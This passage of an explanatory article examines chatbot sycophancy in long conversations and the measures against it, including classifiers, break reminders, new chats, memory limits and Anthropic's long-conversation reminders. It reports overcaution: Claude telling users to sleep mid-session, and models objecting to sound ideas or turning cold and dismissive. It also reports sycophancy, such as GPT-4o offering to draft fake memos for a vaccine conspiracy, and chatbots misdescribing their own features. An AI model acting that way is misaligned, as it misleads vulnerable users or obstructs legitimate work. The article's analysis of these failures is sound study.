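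Adler's finding shows that the classifiers respond to an extreme case, but not how often they would flag harmless conversations. Because spirals are rare, even a low error rate could make most flags wrong. Suppose 100 out of a million conversations are spirals, and a classifier catches 90 of them but also wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would raise about 10,000 false alarms, so fewer than one flag in 100 would be right. That might be acceptable if a flag only leads to a gentle suggestion, but not if it leads to a warning that the user may be ill. A classifier that detects agreement would also miss errors like the volunteer's, where the model's tone was reasonable.

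OpenAI now acts on some of these signals. *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* describes moving such conversations to safer models. GPT-6 Astra's system card describes a safeguard that combines safety signals from several conversations. OpenAI tested this safeguard on self-harm and violence.

In October 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model with help from more than 170 mental health experts. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the update led to 65 to 80% fewer replies that fell short of the company's standards. Georgetown Law (2025) objects that OpenAI did not explain in detail how it identified problematic exchanges, and that its later figures may not be comparable. Adler, quoted in Santa Clara University's *About chatbot psychosis*, says that companies are more inclined to publish analyses that reflect well on them.

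Some of Adler's proposals need no new technology. He says companies should give a chatbot an up-to-date list of its features and regularly test whether it describes them honestly, so that it doesn't promise to report a conversation when it can't. He also says they should staff their support teams properly. When Brooks complained that OpenAI's first personal reply had missed the point, OpenAI replied with a general message about hallucination that encouraged him to give bad answers a thumbs-down.

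*AI Craziness Mitigation Efforts* describes another proposal, which is to make chatbots less ready to ask follow-up questions. One of Kirgis and colleagues' conversations, about a vaccine conspiracy, shows why this could help. GPT-4o offered to draft a fictional whistleblower's memo, then suggested writing a fake official denial to go with it. Each offer gave the user something to do next but no reason to believe the theory.

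### Breaks, new chats and memory

OpenAI has added reminders to take breaks during long sessions. A break gives the user time to think or talk to someone else, but it doesn't change the conversation's history. If the user returns to the same chat, the model will still be working from the same mistaken replies.

Adler also wants companies to nudge users to start a new chat. Nolan reports that OpenAI has acknowledged its safety features can degrade in long conversations. A new chat also removes the model's earlier replies. Removing them helped GPT-4o in the experiments with split instructions, but an error can still return through a pasted summary or stored memory.

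OpenAI has said that memory can make sycophancy worse, according to Techyes' *Openai chatgpt sycophancy update what went wrong*. ChatGPT has a temporary chat mode, which Kirgis and colleagues used to keep their conversations from affecting one another, but users have to choose it. Turning memory off also has a drawback, because a person who opens ten chats a day about the same delusion may look unremarkable in each one, and only a system that connects the chats would detect the pattern.

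The evidence for these measures varies a great deal:

| Measure | What researchers or companies tested |
|---|---|
| Training against sycophancy | One new reply at the end of a real conversation (Anthropic); 20-turn simulated conversations (Kirgis and colleagues) |
| Classifiers | 200 messages from one very long exchange, after it had ended |
| Starting a new chat | Single replies to a full list of instructions, compared with replies in the old conversation |
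| Limiting memory | Single replies, with and without a profile of the user |
| Break reminders | None of the experiments above |

### The case against a more critical chatbot

Anthropic has also tried to change how Claude behaves partway through long conversations. According to Codependent AI's *The truth about long conversation reminders*, a post on a blog about relationships with chatbots, the software adds hidden text to the user's message once a conversation passes a certain length or a classifier flags something. The text tells Claude to skip flattery, evaluate theories critically and avoid reinforcing beliefs that may be symptoms of mania or psychosis.

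Users could read the reminders in Claude's displayed reasoning. In *The Long Conversation Problem*, Fitzgerald calls this dehumanising surveillance and compares it to a restaurant manager telling a waiter, within a customer's hearing, to stop being friendly because the customer has stayed too long. One user he quotes said that every long conversation had turned into a discussion of the reminders, which made Claude essentially unusable for extended work. Fitzgerald argues that companies should build the intended behaviour into training and keep the mechanism hidden from users.

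His essay gives no measurements of the harm it describes, and a good colleague would do much of what is in the reminder anyway. Hiding the text completely would create another problem, because the user couldn't tell whether Claude had found a flaw or had only been told to look for one. The objection to using length as a trigger is stronger. A sound project that lasts for weeks would set off the reminder, while the library mistake happened in exchange 2, before the conversation was long.

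Concern for users can misfire in other ways. Fortune's *Claude is telling users to go to sleep mid-session* (2026) describes a habit that nobody, including Anthropic, seemed to understand fully. Noqta (2026) reports that Claude sometimes told users to sleep at 8:30 in the morning, and suggests that instructions about wellbeing, including the long-conversation reminder, caused the habit. An Anthropic employee called it "a bit of a character tic" and said the company hoped to fix it in future models.

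Anthropic's changes to the reminders themselves are less clear. Codependent AI says many people began receiving them "all over again" in 2026, which suggests they had become less common for a while. The training behind Opus 4.7 is closer to what Fitzgerald wants because it changes the model instead of adding instructions during a chat, but Anthropic does not present it as a response to these complaints.

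A model that objects to most ideas, good or bad, can also lead users who take its objections seriously to abandon sound work. Suppose half of users' ideas are sound, and a model objects to 90% of the flawed ones and 80% of the sound ones. An objection then lowers the chance that an idea is sound only from 50% to 47%, so the user learns almost nothing from it.

Pulipaka and colleagues designed their test to catch this failure as well as sycophancy. In one example, a team leader insists that a colleague missed a deadline on purpose. The model should not agree just because the leader is upset or senior. But if the leader then shows it a verified message in which the colleague admits it, a model that still calls the claim unproven also fails.

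Researchers tested eight models in conversations of ten messages in total. Under sustained pressure the models gave in to the user, and when told to put accuracy first, they often became cold and dismissive. Users may not accept a colder chatbot in exchange for accuracy. Kirgis and colleagues cite press reports of a backlash against GPT-5's colder replies, and Landymore writes that OpenAI later made its chatbot sycophantic again.
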